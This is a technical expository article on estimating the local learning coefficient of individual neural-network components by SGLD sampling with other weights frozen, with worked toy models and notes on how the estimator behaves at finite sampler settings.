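# Measuring What One Part of a Neural Network Has Learned by Sampling Only Its Weights

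## What is sampled and what is held fixed

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and the finished network works without anyone knowing what each weight is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

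Many methods in the field alter the signals that run through a network and watch the output, while a smaller group alters the weights. The researcher picks one part of a trained network, lets its weights drift at random a short way from their trained values, holds all other weights fixed, and records how much worse the network predicts. If the predictions get worse quickly, and in many directions of drift, the trained values of that part hold a lot of detail that the predictions depend on. The mathematics comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many different weight settings compute the same function.

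### Weights, loss and components

Most of the experiments concern transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position the network outputs a probability for each token that might come next. The loss at a single position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually followed, so it is about 0.69 when that probability is one half and zero when it is one. The network's loss is the average over positions and texts. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained a two-layer language model of about 3 million weights on this loss, and later work on single components used the same model.

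Here w is the complete list of weights, L(w) is the loss at those weights, and w* is the list of weights found by training. As w varies, L(w) forms a surface called the loss landscape, and w* should lie near the bottom of one of its valleys.

A transformer keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each token position and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads and usually one multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. An attention head computes how relevant each earlier position is to the current one, mixes information from those positions according to relevance, and adds the mixture to the current vector. An MLP block processes each position separately, using two weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them, and adds its result to that position's vector. The vector entering a layer is therefore the sum of the token's initial encoding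 and the outputs of all earlier layers. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

A component is a chosen subset of the weights. An attention head's component is its share of four matrices. The query and key matrices determine which positions the head attends to, and the value and output matrices determine what it adds to the residual stream. An MLP block's component is its input and output matrices. Pythia-1B, an openly released model with about a billion weights, has 16 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP block. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) therefore counts 144 components. Other groupings are just as legitimate. For example, *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats all of a model's attention heads as one component.

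Choosing a component divides the network's weights into the component's weights, v, and all the others, u. We write w = (u, v) for the full set of weights and w* = (u*, v*) for their trained values.

### The local posterior

"Drift at random a short way" needs a precise rule. The usual one is a probability distribution over weights, the local posterior:

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ L(w) − (γ/2) |w − w*|² )

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; nobody needs to compute the constant that makes the total probability equal one. L(w) is the average loss per training example and n is the number of examples, so n L(w) is the total loss. The inverse temperature β appears only in the product nβ, which sets how strongly the distribution penalises loss: if L(w) rises by 1/(nβ), the probability density falls by a factor of about 2.7. When nβ is high, only weights that predict almost as well as w* have appreciable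 probability. The last term contains the squared distance from the trained weights w*, and the localization strength γ sets how strongly this term keeps the draws near them. Ji and colleagues compare the procedure to dropping marbles near the bottom of a valley and recording the height at which each one comes to rest.

In the theory behind the method, all draws come from a small ball around w*. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) replaced the ball's hard boundary with the smooth γ term because a hard boundary is awkward to sample within. If γ is too small, the draws can drift into a different valley of the loss. If it is too large, the pull towards w* outweighs the loss, and the draws spread out in the same way whatever the network has learned.

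Here the "posterior" is a probe, a distribution over the weights whose width the researcher sets. The term comes from Bayesian statistics, where a posterior describes what a reasoner should believe about the weights after seeing the data. It doesn't have that role here because the weights are known exactly.

With two groups of weights, u and v, there are three distributions to keep apart.

- The conditional distribution of v holds u at its trained values: p(v | u*) ∝ exp( −nβ L(u*, v) − (γ/2) |v − v*|² ).
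- The joint distribution p(u, v) is the full posterior, in which all the weights vary together.
- The marginal distribution of v also lets u vary, and then averages it out: p(v) = ∫ p(u, v) du.

Component-restricted sampling uses the conditional distribution, which Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) introduced for this purpose in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. The term "component-restricted posterior" refers to this distribution throughout.

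The choice matters because weights can compensate for one another. Suppose the output depends only on the sum of two weights, one in the component and one outside it. If the outside weight is frozen, any change to the inside weight changes the sum and increases the loss, so the conditional distribution is narrow. If both can move, a change in the outside weight can cancel a change in the inside weight, so the marginal distribution is wide. The conditional distribution measures how precisely the component's weights must be set when the rest of the network stays as training left it, while the marginal distribution measures how precisely they must be set when the rest of the network can adjust.

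### The local learning coefficient

The quantity that researchers most often extract from these distributions is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. Its definition involves no sampling. Take a small tolerance ε and collect all the weight settings near w* whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε. Call the volume of that set V(ε). As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks too, and in the simplest case it follows a power law:

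V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the LLC. (In general a power of log(1/ε) multiplies the right-hand side, which does not alter λ.)

For a single weight x with loss x², the acceptable values lie between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. If the loss is x⁴, it is flatter near the minimum, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), and λ = 1/4. If the loss does not depend on x, the interval never shrinks and λ = 0. A network with d weights has λ = d/2, the maximum, when the data constrain every weight quadratically. So the LLC is roughly a count of the directions in weight space that the data constrain, where flatter directions count for less. But the contributions of different directions do not always add up. Lau and colleagues give the example of two weights with loss x²y⁴, for which λ is 1/4 in total, because the loss is zero along both axes and the region of acceptable values is therefore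 large.

More familiar measures of flatness use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Hoogland and colleagues point out that flat directions contribute nothing to the Hessian's trace, and that its rank does not distinguish a direction in which the loss rises like x⁴ from one in which it never rises. The LLC distinguishes these two cases. It also stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, so rewriting the same network in different units does not change it.

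The LLC has a reading in terms of information. To single out a region that fills a fraction V of some reference ball takes −log₂ V bits. To go from tolerance ε to tolerance ε/2 therefore takes

log₂ [ V(ε) / V(ε/2) ] = λ

further bits. An LLC of 20 means that someone who has already specified the weights closely must supply 20 more bits of precision to halve the remaining excess loss. This is the sense in which a higher LLC means a more complex solution.

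Complexity in this sense depends on the model that implements the function. Lau and colleagues show this with a deliberately odd one-weight model, x⁸f₁ + (1 − x⁸)f₂, where x runs from 0 to 1, f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The simple function is at x = 1 and has a learning coefficient of 1/2. The lookup table is at x = 0, where x⁸ is extremely flat, so its coefficient is only 1/16 and it counts as less complex. Lau and colleagues suggest that real networks may be less prone to this because their weights act more like source code than like a tuning knob, but this is a conjecture. A low LLC for an attention head shows that the head's weights need little precision, but whether a person would find its function simple is a separate empirical question.

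### Estimating it from samples

Nobody can measure volumes directly in a space of a million dimensions. Lau and colleagues proposed an estimate that needs only an average over the local posterior:

estimated λ = nβ ( E[L(w)] − L(w*) )

E[L(w)] is the average loss over draws from the local posterior, and L(w*) is the loss of the trained network. Their difference is the expected excess loss.

A quadratic valley shows why this counts constrained directions. Take one direction with loss (μ/2)x², where μ is the curvature. The local posterior along x is then a Gaussian with variance 1/(nβμ + γ), and the expected excess loss is μ/2 times that variance. Multiplying by nβ gives

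½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

A direction contributes almost exactly 1/2 to the estimate when its curvature is large compared with γ/(nβ), and close to zero when its curvature is small. The estimate for the whole valley is the sum of these contributions. Ji and colleagues point out that, at any finite setting of nβ and γ, the estimate depends on how steep the directions are as well as on how many there are, so two networks with identical true LLCs can give different estimates. Researchers can sensibly compare estimates only if they used the same settings.

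For valleys that are not quadratic, the justification uses the free energy, which is the negative logarithm of the total posterior weight near w*. With n examples, the free energy grows as n L(w*) + λ log n, and Watanabe showed that averaging the loss at inverse temperature β = 1/log n recovers both terms. Lau and colleagues adapted this result to the neighbourhood of a single solution. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the estimate still has the right exponent when the smooth γ term replaces the ball. In practice, researchers often depart from the theoretical temperature because, as *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) explains, the sampler behaves better at other values.

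The component LLC applies the same recipe to v alone. In an interview with Filan, in *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Hoogland puts it as "freeze some weights and measure the learning coefficient of a subset of weights". In the volume definition, u stays at u* and only the volume of acceptable settings of v counts. In the estimator, the average runs over the conditional distribution:

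estimated component λ = nβ ( E[L(u*, v)] − L(u*, v*) )

Wang and colleagues call this the weight-refined LLC, or wrLLC. It cannot exceed half the number of weights in the component. The LLCs of a network's components need not add up to the LLC of the whole network. For a quadratic loss, Ji and colleagues prove that the estimate for a group of components sampled together is at most the sum of their separate estimates, and is strictly less when the components' effects on the loss are coupled.

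A second refinement, the data-refined LLC, replaces the loss on the training data with the loss on a chosen dataset, such as computer code, both when drawing the samples and when averaging. Wang and colleagues combine the two refinements and interpret the result as the amount of information that one component holds about the patterns in one kind of text. A related quantity, the susceptibility, measures how a component's expected excess loss changes when the data mixture shifts slightly.

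### Drawing the samples with SGLD

The estimator requires draws from the local posterior. The standard way to get them is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which amounts to ordinary gradient descent with added noise. In outline:

1. Start at the trained weights w*.
2. Take a small random batch of examples and compute the batch loss and its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
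3. Move the weights by (h/2) · ( −nβ · gradient + γ(w* − w) ), where h is a small step size. The first term goes downhill and the second pulls back towards w*.
4. Add independent Gaussian noise of variance h to every weight.
5. Record the batch loss and return to step 2, thousands of times over.
6. Discard the early part of the run, known as the burn-in, average the remaining losses, subtract L(w*), and multiply by nβ.

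The noise spreads the weights outwards, while the gradient and the γ term bring them back. With infinitely small steps and exact gradients, the equilibrium distribution of this process would be the local posterior. With a fixed step size, some error probably remains, as *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) notes. Convergence has been proved for step sizes that shrink over the run, but only under certain conditions. The runs are long; for artificial networks of up to about 100 million weights, Lau and colleagues took 50,000 steps at a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁸ and kept only the last tenth of them.

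To restrict SGLD to a component, the researcher runs the full network on each batch as before but applies steps 3 and 4 only to v. The weights in u receive neither the gradient step nor the noise, so they stay at u* for the entire run. Wang and colleagues describe this as projecting the update onto the component.

Running SGLD on v with u held at u* targets the conditional distribution p(v | u*). SGLD uses a distribution only through the gradient of its log density. With u fixed, the log joint density and the log conditional density differ only by a term that does not depend on v, so their gradients with respect to v are identical. If a researcher instead let every weight move and then looked only at the v coordinates, the draws would come from the marginal distribution of v. The losses recorded during that run would still be losses under the joint distribution, because they reflect the movement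 of every weight.

### What the estimate takes for granted

The construction assumes that w* is a local minimum, meaning that no nearby weights have lower loss. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to establish this in practice, and that they usually estimate the LLC in the middle of training, when the assumption is unlikely to hold. Ji and colleagues work out what happens when it fails in a simple case, with loss ½(x − b)² and draws anchored at x = 0. The draws move towards the true minimum at b, which lowers their average loss and reduces the estimate by an amount proportional to b². If b is large enough, the estimate becomes negative, which reveals the problem because a true LLC is never negative. A smaller offset also lowers the estimate but leaves it positive, so the error can't be detected from the sign.

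Restricting the LLC to a component loosens this requirement slightly, because v* only has to be a minimum while u stays at u*. That can hold even if changing u and v together would lower the loss. Changing the dataset makes the requirement harder to meet. Training pushed w* towards a minimum of the loss on the training mixture, and there is no particular reason why w* should also be a minimum of the loss on code alone. Ji and colleagues address this by replacing the loss with a measure of how far each perturbed network's predictions diverge from those of the unperturbed one. This divergence is zero at w* and never negative, so w* is a minimum. However, the resulting LLC describes how tightly the weights determine the network's existing predictions, whether or not those predictions are right.

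The estimate also assumes that the chain of SGLD steps mixes, meaning that it runs long enough and moves freely enough to represent its target distribution. Existing theory gives little assurance of this. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) surveys the existing convergence proofs and finds that they rely on limits to how fast the gradient can grow away from the minimum. Deep linear networks, which are stacks of weight matrices with no nonlinear function between them, break those limits as soon as they have more than one layer. Theorems also show that the full-gradient version of the algorithm diverges when the gradient grows faster than linearly.

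Despite this, SGLD often works. Deep linear networks are among the few networks for which mathematicians can compute the true LLC, and Lau and colleagues used SGLD to recover it accurately in networks of up to 100 million weights. Hitchcock and Hoogland ran a harder version of the test, with more mixed results. Plain SGLD could reach an average error near zero, but only at step sizes where a significant fraction of runs diverged. It also consistently underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate solutions, those with the flattest surroundings. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, a variant that rescales the step for each weight, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes.

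The next experiments used individual attention heads in a four-layer language model, where nobody knows the right answer. When the step was too large, the rescaled variant failed obviously, returning no number. Plain SGLD could return a believable but wrong number with no obvious warning.

Researchers can check the recorded loss, which should climb at first and then level off. If it is still rising, the estimate is too low. But a flat curve is weak evidence of mixing, since a chain stuck in one part of the neighbourhood also produces one. The draws may also stray too far from the trained network. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that SGLD under standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the resulting average no longer described the trained network's neighbourhood. Wang and colleagues do not vouch for the absolute values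 of their own readings in a transformer, but they have reason to believe that if one head scores above another, its true value is also higher. Trusting the order but not the absolute values seems a reasonable starting point, provided both heads were measured with the same settings.

### Frozen weights and changing activations

Freezing the rest of the network fixes its weights, but its activations, the intermediate numbers computed for each input, can still change. When SGLD changes the weights of a head in the third layer, that head adds something slightly different to the residual stream. Heads in the fourth layer then compute different attention patterns, and the MLP blocks produce different outputs, which changes the final probabilities. The activations computed before that head are unchanged. Each loss in the average therefore comes from running the complete network with one part's weights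 changed.

A component LLC therefore describes a component in its place in the network, including what later layers do with its output. If a head computes something elaborate that no later layer uses, disturbing its weights doesn't change the loss, and its component LLC is zero. Later layers may also amplify a small change or absorb it. For example, interpretability researchers know of backup heads, which take over a task when the head that normally performs it drops out. This takeover happens in the activations, without any change to the weights, so component-restricted sampling allows it. The method does rule out compensation by weights elsewhere in the network, which is the entire difference between the conditional distribution and the joint one.

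The established alternatives intervene on activations. Ablation leaves a component's weights unchanged but replaces its output with zero, with its average output over many inputs, or with its output on another input, and measures the change in loss. A large change means that the network's predictions depend on what the component normally contributes.

Patching copies activations from one run of the model into another to find which components contribute to an effect. Path patching is a narrower form that replaces a component's output only in the input to one chosen later component, which tests a single route through the network.

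Every draw from a component-restricted posterior is equivalent to some patch. Ji and colleagues show that if a researcher changes a head's weights, records the head's new output at every position, and patches that output into the original network, the predictions are identical to those of the network with the changed weights. The predictions match because everything downstream receives the same input in both cases. However, an arbitrary patch need not match any change to the component's weights. Zero-ablation does, because it is equivalent to setting the component's output matrix to zero (and, for an MLP block, its output bias too), but that setting is a single point, normally far outside the neighbourhood that the local posterior is meant to cover.

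## Toy models where the exact answer is known

A reader can work out the volumes that define each LLC by hand in a model with two to four weights, but not in a transformer. These small models show that the LLCs of a model's parts do not determine the LLC of the whole model.

### Four small regressions

In each of these models, the correct prediction is always zero. Each input is a random number with mean zero and average square one, and the model multiplies it by an expression in its weights. The loss is the average squared prediction. A model that outputs (u − v)x therefore has loss (u − v)², and a model that outputs ux₁ + vx₂ from two independent inputs has loss u² + v². The trained weights are all zero, which gives zero loss.

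For the LLC of one component, the other weights stay at zero. For the LLC of the whole model, u and v both vary within a fixed region around the origin. The size of that region affects the constant in front of the power law but not the exponent.

If the loss is L = u² + v², fixing u = 0 leaves v², the one-weight case worked earlier, so v has LLC 1/2. By symmetry, u also has LLC 1/2. When both vary, the weights with loss at most ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so the two weights together have LLC 1, the sum of their separate LLCs.

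The LLCs add in this way whenever the loss is a sum L₁(u) + L₂(v) of two terms that are both zero at the trained weights and nonnegative near them. The total is below ε whenever both terms are below ε/2, and only if both terms are below ε. The joint volume therefore lies between V₁(ε/2)V₂(ε/2) and V₁(ε)V₂(ε), and both bounds have exponent λ₁ + λ₂.

Now take L = (u − v)². With u = 0 the loss is again v², so each weight alone still has LLC 1/2. For the whole, let u and v each run from −1 to 1, a square of area 4. The condition |u − v| < √ε excludes two triangular corners, which together have area (2 − √ε)². What remains is

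V(ε) = 4 − (2 − √ε)² = 4√ε − ε

For small ε the first term dominates, so the whole model has LLC 1/2. The LLCs of its parts sum to 1, which is twice as large. This happens because only the difference between the weights affects the output, and that one constraint is counted in full each time a part is measured.

The error goes the other way for L = (uv)². With u = 0 the loss is zero whatever v is, so v has LLC 0, and so does u. The whole is not free, however, because the loss rises when both weights move. In the quadrant where both are positive, the condition is uv < √ε. If u is below √ε, every v up to 1 is acceptable, which gives an area of √ε. If u is larger, v must stay below √ε/u, and the integral of √ε/u from √ε to 1 is √ε · ½ log(1/ε). Over all four quadrants,

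V(ε) = 4√ε ( 1 + ½ log(1/ε) )

The exponent is 1/2, with the extra logarithm that the general volume law allows. The parts sum to 0 and the whole is 1/2.

Because of the logarithm, the slope of log V against log ε approaches the exponent 1/2 slowly. It equals 1/2 − 1/(2 + log(1/ε)), which is still only 0.44 when ε is one millionth. Sampling estimates also converge slowly. A formula that Ji and colleagues give for losses with such a logarithmic factor puts the estimate for (uv)² at about 1/2 − 1/log(nβ) when nβ is large. They obtain this loss from a small model of redundancy that outputs a + b − ab and is trained to output 1. At a = b = 1, either weight can change without changing the output, as long as the other stays at 1. Substituting a = 1 + u and b = 1 + v gives an output of 1 − uv and a squared error of (uv)².

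The last loss is L = (|v|² − u)², where v now stands for three weights and u for one. With v fixed at 0, the condition L < ε becomes u² < ε, so u has LLC 1/2. With u fixed at 0, it becomes |v|⁴ < ε, which describes a ball of radius ε^(1/4) and volume (4π/3)ε^(3/4), so v has LLC 3/4. When all four weights vary, with v restricted to a ball of radius 1/2, the acceptable values of u for each v form an interval of length 2√ε centred on |v|². The total volume is therefore 2√ε times the volume of the ball, so the four weights together have LLC 1/2, which is less than the LLC of v alone.

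| Loss | LLC of u | LLC of v | Sum of parts | LLC of whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| (u − v)² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| (uv)² | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| (v₁² + v₂² + v₃² − u)² | 1/2 | 3/4 | 5/4 | 1/2 |

So the sum of the component LLCs can equal, exceed or fall below the joint LLC, and a single component's LLC can exceed it. A component LLC is therefore not, in general, that component's share of the network's complexity, and a claim such as "this head accounts for 5% of the model's complexity" has no clear meaning unless the loss separates.

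In the last row, the exact solutions of |v|² = u form a bowl-shaped surface in the four-dimensional weight space. When all the weights can move, they can slide along the bowl in three directions without changing the loss. Freezing u at zero restricts them to a flat slice that touches the bowl only at its lowest point, so no free direction is left. The loss on this slice, |v|⁴, is very flat near that point, but it rises in all three directions. Each direction contributes 1/4, for a total of 3/4, which exceeds the 1/2 for the whole model.

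With d weights in v, the same calculation gives the part an LLC of d/4, so it exceeds the LLC of the whole only when d is at least 3. Ji and colleagues work through the case d = 1, where the part's LLC is 1/4, and use it to warn against computing component LLCs from first derivatives at the trained point. At the origin, the first derivative of the output with respect to v is zero, which would suggest an LLC of zero, but the true value is d/4.

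### Checking the last case against published results

A part can be more complex than the whole, which is surprising enough to need a check. Algebraic geometers call the same exponent the real log canonical threshold and define it as the value of s below which the integral of |f|^(−s) near the point is finite. The two definitions agree. If V(ε) grows like ε^λ, the volume of weights with loss between ε and ε + dε is proportional to ε^(λ−1) dε. The integral of L^(−s) is then proportional to ∫ ε^(λ−s−1) dε, which is finite near zero exactly when s < λ.

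Jaudon (2026), in *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs*, gives the threshold of (x² + y² + z²)^k as 3/(2k). The loss |v|⁴ is the case k = 2, so its threshold is 3/4, as above. The loss for the whole model is the square of |v|² − u. The zero set of |v|² − u is smooth and has one dimension fewer than the space around it, and Jaudon gives the threshold of such a function as 1. Squaring a function halves its threshold, because |f²|^(−s) = |f|^(−2s), so the threshold for the whole model is 1/2.

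Jaudon also gives a direct counterexample on restriction. The function x² + y² + z² + w³ has threshold 1 at the origin, but its threshold rises to 3/2 on the slice w = 0. The function takes negative values, so it can't serve as an excess loss, but its square can. Squaring halves both thresholds, to 1/2 for the full function and 3/4 for the slice, the same pair as in the table.

*A short course on geometric motivic integration* includes a theorem that restricting a function to a smooth hypersurface cannot raise its log canonical threshold. The theorem does not rule out this example, because it concerns complex variables and network weights are real. If weights could be complex, the equation x² + y² + z² = 0 would have a whole surface of solutions, such as (1, i, 0), and the threshold of |v|⁴, written as the polynomial (x² + y² + z²)², would be 1/2, no more than that of the whole. With real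 weights, only the origin solves the equation. *On real log canonical thresholds* (2007) had already given a function whose real threshold is 3/4 and whose complex threshold is 2/3.

The LLC of v is 3/4 only at the origin. If training had found another exact solution, with u fixed at some u₀ > 0, the acceptable values of v would form a thin shell around a sphere of radius √u₀. The shell's thickness would be proportional to √ε, so v would have LLC 1/2, no more than the whole. Jaudon describes a similar jump, in which x² + y² + z² + tz has threshold 3/2 when t = 0 and threshold 1 for every other t. The loss (uv)² is also exceptional at the origin. At a solution with v = 0 and u = u₀ ≠ 0, the LLCs of u and v are 0 and 1/2, which add up to the whole's LLC of 1/2.

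These points matter even if training never hits one exactly, because a measurement at finite tolerance cannot distinguish an exact hit from a near one. As long as √ε is much larger than u₀, the shell has no visible hole, and its volume grows like ε^(3/4), just as it does at the origin. The exponent changes to 1/2 only at tolerances below about u₀². A sampler working at a coarser tolerance would therefore return the exceptional value across a neighbourhood.

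### Two matrices that act only through their product

Transformers contain many pairs of matrices that affect the output only through their product. The simplest version has two d by d matrices, A and B, whose product should equal a fixed target M. The loss is the sum of the squared entries of AB − M. Let the trained matrices A* and B* be invertible, with A*B* = M.

If B is frozen at B* and only A varies, the error is AB* − A*B* = (A − A*)B*. Because B* is invertible, this is zero only when A = A*, and the loss is quadratic and rises in all d² directions. The LLC of A is therefore d²/2. The same argument with A and B swapped gives d²/2 for B.

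To find the LLC of the pair, we can change coordinates from (A, B) to (P, B), where P = AB. Near the trained weights this change is smooth and reversible, since A = PB⁻¹, so it doesn't change the LLC. In the new coordinates the loss is the sum of the squared entries of P − M. It rises quadratically in the d² entries of P and doesn't depend on B, so the pair also has LLC d²/2. With d = 2, the two matrices have eight weights in total, and the LLC is 2 for each matrix alone and for the pair.

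The missing half arises because a change in one matrix can compensate for a change in the other. Replacing A by AG and B by G⁻¹B, for any invertible G, leaves the product unchanged, and this allows d² independent small changes. Freezing either matrix rules out all of them. These replacements are smooth and reversible, so any two settings of A and B related by one have the same LLC. Hitchcock and Hoogland use this fact to compute exact LLCs for deep linear networks at typical weights, by moving to simpler weights with the same LLC.

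When d = 1, the loss is (ab − m)², which connects this example to the regressions above. If the target m is not zero, a small change in one number can cancel a small change in the other, and the LLC is 1/2 for each number alone and 1/2 for both together, as for (u − v)². If m = 0 and both trained weights are zero, the loss is (uv)², and the LLC is 0 for each number alone and 1/2 for both together. So the sum of the separate LLCs can be larger or smaller than the joint LLC in the same architecture, depending on what it has learned.

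An attention head contains two such products. Leaving aside bias terms and a constant scale factor, the score with which position i attends to position j is

xᵢᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ xⱼ

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the vectors at the two positions, and W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices. Only their product matters. The value and output matrices likewise act through a product.

These matrices are not square, which greatly changes the size of the effect. Let D be the width of the residual stream and k the width of the head, so W_Q and W_K are each D by k. Suppose the data constrain every entry of the product. By the argument above, each matrix alone has LLC Dk/2, for a sum of Dk. Together the matrices have 2Dk weights, but k² directions in weight space are free because changing one matrix by a k by k matrix G can be compensated for in the other. Ji and colleagues prove that if the predictions respond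 to r independent directions of the weights, and r is constant throughout a neighbourhood, then the LLC is r/2. Here r = 2Dk − k², so the pair has LLC Dk − k²/2.

In Pythia-1B, D is 2,048 and k is 256. Each matrix alone would have an LLC of 262,144, for a sum of 524,288. The pair together would have an LLC of 491,520, which is one sixteenth less than that sum. For square matrices, the reduction is one half. One sixteenth is an upper estimate of the reduction for this model's query and key matrices, because Pythia rotates part of each query and key by an angle that depends on position, which rules out some choices of G.

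The matrix example also shows that totals across components are not comparable when researchers draw the component boundaries differently. If all four matrices of a head form one component, the sampler can change the query and key matrices together, and the reading counts their product once. If each matrix is its own component, the key matrix stays frozen while the query matrix moves, and the two readings count some of the same information twice.

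Treating the whole head as one component accounts only for compensation between weights inside that head. Different heads can also compensate for one another if the data make their outputs overlap, although no exact symmetry guarantees this. Ji and colleagues measured this effect in the eight heads of Pythia-1B's first layer, where sampling all the heads together gave an estimate 5.8% below the sum of their separate estimates. How much overlap such a difference reflects depends on the sampler's settings, as the next calculation shows.

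### What the estimate returns at finite settings

Everything so far concerns the limit of vanishing tolerance. A real estimate uses finite values of nβ and γ. For a quadratic loss it has an exact formula. Write L = ½ wᵀHw, with the trained weights at zero and H the Hessian. The local posterior is then a Gaussian whose precision matrix (the inverse of its covariance matrix) is nβH + γI. Along the eigenvectors of H the directions separate, and each one contributes the amount derived earlier for a single quadratic direction. With μᵢ for the eigenvalues, which are the curvatures in those directions,

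estimate = ½ Σᵢ nβμᵢ / (nβμᵢ + γ)

Ji and colleagues identify this as half the effective number of well-determined parameters, a quantity David MacKay introduced for Bayesian neural networks in 1992. The same formula applies to a single component, using the eigenvalues of its block of H, because freezing the other weights removes their rows and columns from H.

Consider two weights with Hessian

H = [[1, 0.99], [0.99, 1]]

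The loss is ½(u² + v²) + 0.99uv. Both eigenvalues, 1.99 and 0.01, are positive, so the true LLCs are 1/2 for each weight and 1 for the pair, and they add exactly. Set nβ = 30 and γ = 200. Each weight alone has curvature 1, and its estimate is

½ · 30 / (30 + 200) = 0.065

The estimate for the pair is

½ · ( 59.7 / 259.7 + 0.3 / 200.3 ) = ½ · ( 0.2299 + 0.0015 ) = 0.116

The joint estimate is 11% lower than the sum of the separate estimates (0.130), although the true LLCs add exactly. All three estimates are far below the true values because γ is large compared with nβ times the curvatures.

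The formula depends on nβ and γ only through their ratio, so it is easy to see what other settings would give.

| nβ/γ | Each weight alone | Sum | Both together | Joint estimate below sum by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.1% |
| 0.15 | 0.065 | 0.130 | 0.116 | 11% |
| 30 | 0.484 | 0.968 | 0.607 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.2% |

The gap almost vanishes when the ratio is very large or very small. At very large ratios, the estimates approach the true LLCs, which add up across components in this example. At very small ratios, the estimate is proportional to the sum of the diagonal entries of H, which always adds up across components. At intermediate ratios, the nearly flat direction with curvature 0.01 contributes little to the estimate, so the pair appears to have only one constrained direction, much like (u − v)². A shortfall of 5.8% for eight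 heads could therefore come from weakly coupled heads or from strongly coupled heads under tight localization.

The step size of the sampler matters as well. Let h be the SGLD step size and write κ = nβμ + γ for the precision in one direction. Each step multiplies the displacement by a = 1 − hκ/2 and adds noise of variance h. In equilibrium the variance V must satisfy V = a²V + h, so

V = h / (1 − a²) = (1/κ) · 1 / (1 − hκ/4)

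The exact variance along a direction of steepness κ is 1/κ, and a finite step size h inflates that direction's contribution by the factor 1/(1 − hκ/4). This factor grows with κ, and the steepest direction of the pair (κ = 259.7) is steeper than either weight alone (κ = 230). With h = 0.004, the estimates become 0.085 for each weight and 0.156 for the pair, so the gap between the sum of the separate estimates and the pair's estimate shrinks from 11% to 8%. This calculation assumes exact gradients and a long run. Ji and colleagues give a version for runs of limited length that start at the trained weights, where too short a run lowers every contribution.

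### Conditional and marginal variance

For quadratic losses the gap between the sum of the parts and the whole comes directly from the difference between conditional and marginal variance. Take any two-weight Gaussian density proportional to

exp( −½ ( a u² + 2c uv + b v² ) )

Freezing u at zero leaves exp(−½ b v²), so the conditional variance of v is 1/b. To find the marginal variance, complete the square in u:

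a u² + 2c uv + b v² = a ( u + cv/a )² + ( b − c²/a ) v²

Integrating over u removes the first term and leaves a Gaussian in v with variance 1/(b − c²/a). The correlation between u and v is ρ = −c/√(ab), so the marginal variance exceeds the conditional variance by the factor

b / ( b − c²/a ) = 1 / ( 1 − ρ² )

At a correlation of 0.9 or −0.9, this is 1/0.19, or about 5.3. A sampler that moves only v would then explore a range about 2.3 times narrower (the square root of 5.3) than v covers when u moves too.

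The quantity b − c²/a is the curvature in v when u is re-optimized for each value of v. For the Hessian above without localization, the correlation is −0.99, and adjusting u reduces the curvature in v from 1 to 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, a factor of about 50. A component-restricted reading holds u fixed, so it uses the curvature of 1 and misses this reduction.

The loss lets the two weights compensate for each other a great deal, but the localization term, γ, holds each weight so close to its trained value that the draws show little of this compensation. With nβ = 30 and γ = 200, the precision matrix has 230 on the diagonal and 29.7 off it, so the correlation between the draws is only −0.13 and the marginal variance is only 1.7% larger than the conditional variance.

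The estimate can be rewritten in terms of these variances. Since nβμ/(nβμ + γ) = 1 − γ/(nβμ + γ), a single weight sampled alone contributes

½ ( 1 − γ × its conditional variance )

When all the weights vary, the sum of γ/(nβμᵢ + γ) over the eigenvalues is γ times the sum of the marginal variances, so each weight in effect contributes

½ ( 1 − γ × its marginal variance )

In the example these are 0.065 and 0.058, and doubling 0.058 gives the joint estimate of 0.116. A marginal variance is never smaller than the corresponding conditional variance, so the joint estimate can't exceed the sum of the separate ones. This is the two-weight case of the inequality that Ji and colleagues prove for components of any size.

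For a quadratic loss, the joint estimate is also at least as large as the estimate for any one component, because deleting rows and the matching columns from a symmetric matrix never raises its k-th largest eigenvalue, for any k. The joint estimate therefore lies between the largest component estimate and the sum of the component estimates. These limits can fail for the losses (uv)² and (|v|² − u)² because they contain terms of higher order.

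Strong localization also makes those higher-order terms the hardest to detect. In the earlier example (|v|² − u)², the true LLCs are 1/2 for u and 3/4 for v. With nβ = 30 and γ = 200 as before, the loss for u alone is u², which has curvature 2, so the estimate is ½ · 60/260 = 0.115. For v alone the loss is |v|⁴. The draws are close to a Gaussian with variance 1/200 in each of the three directions, so the average of |v|⁴ is about 15/200². Multiplying by 30 gives 0.01125, or 0.011 when the slight effect of the loss on the draws is included. The estimate for v is therefore about a tenth of the estimate for u, even though v has the higher true LLC. Reducing γ to 1 gives estimates of 0.49 for u and 0.72 for v, which are in the correct order.

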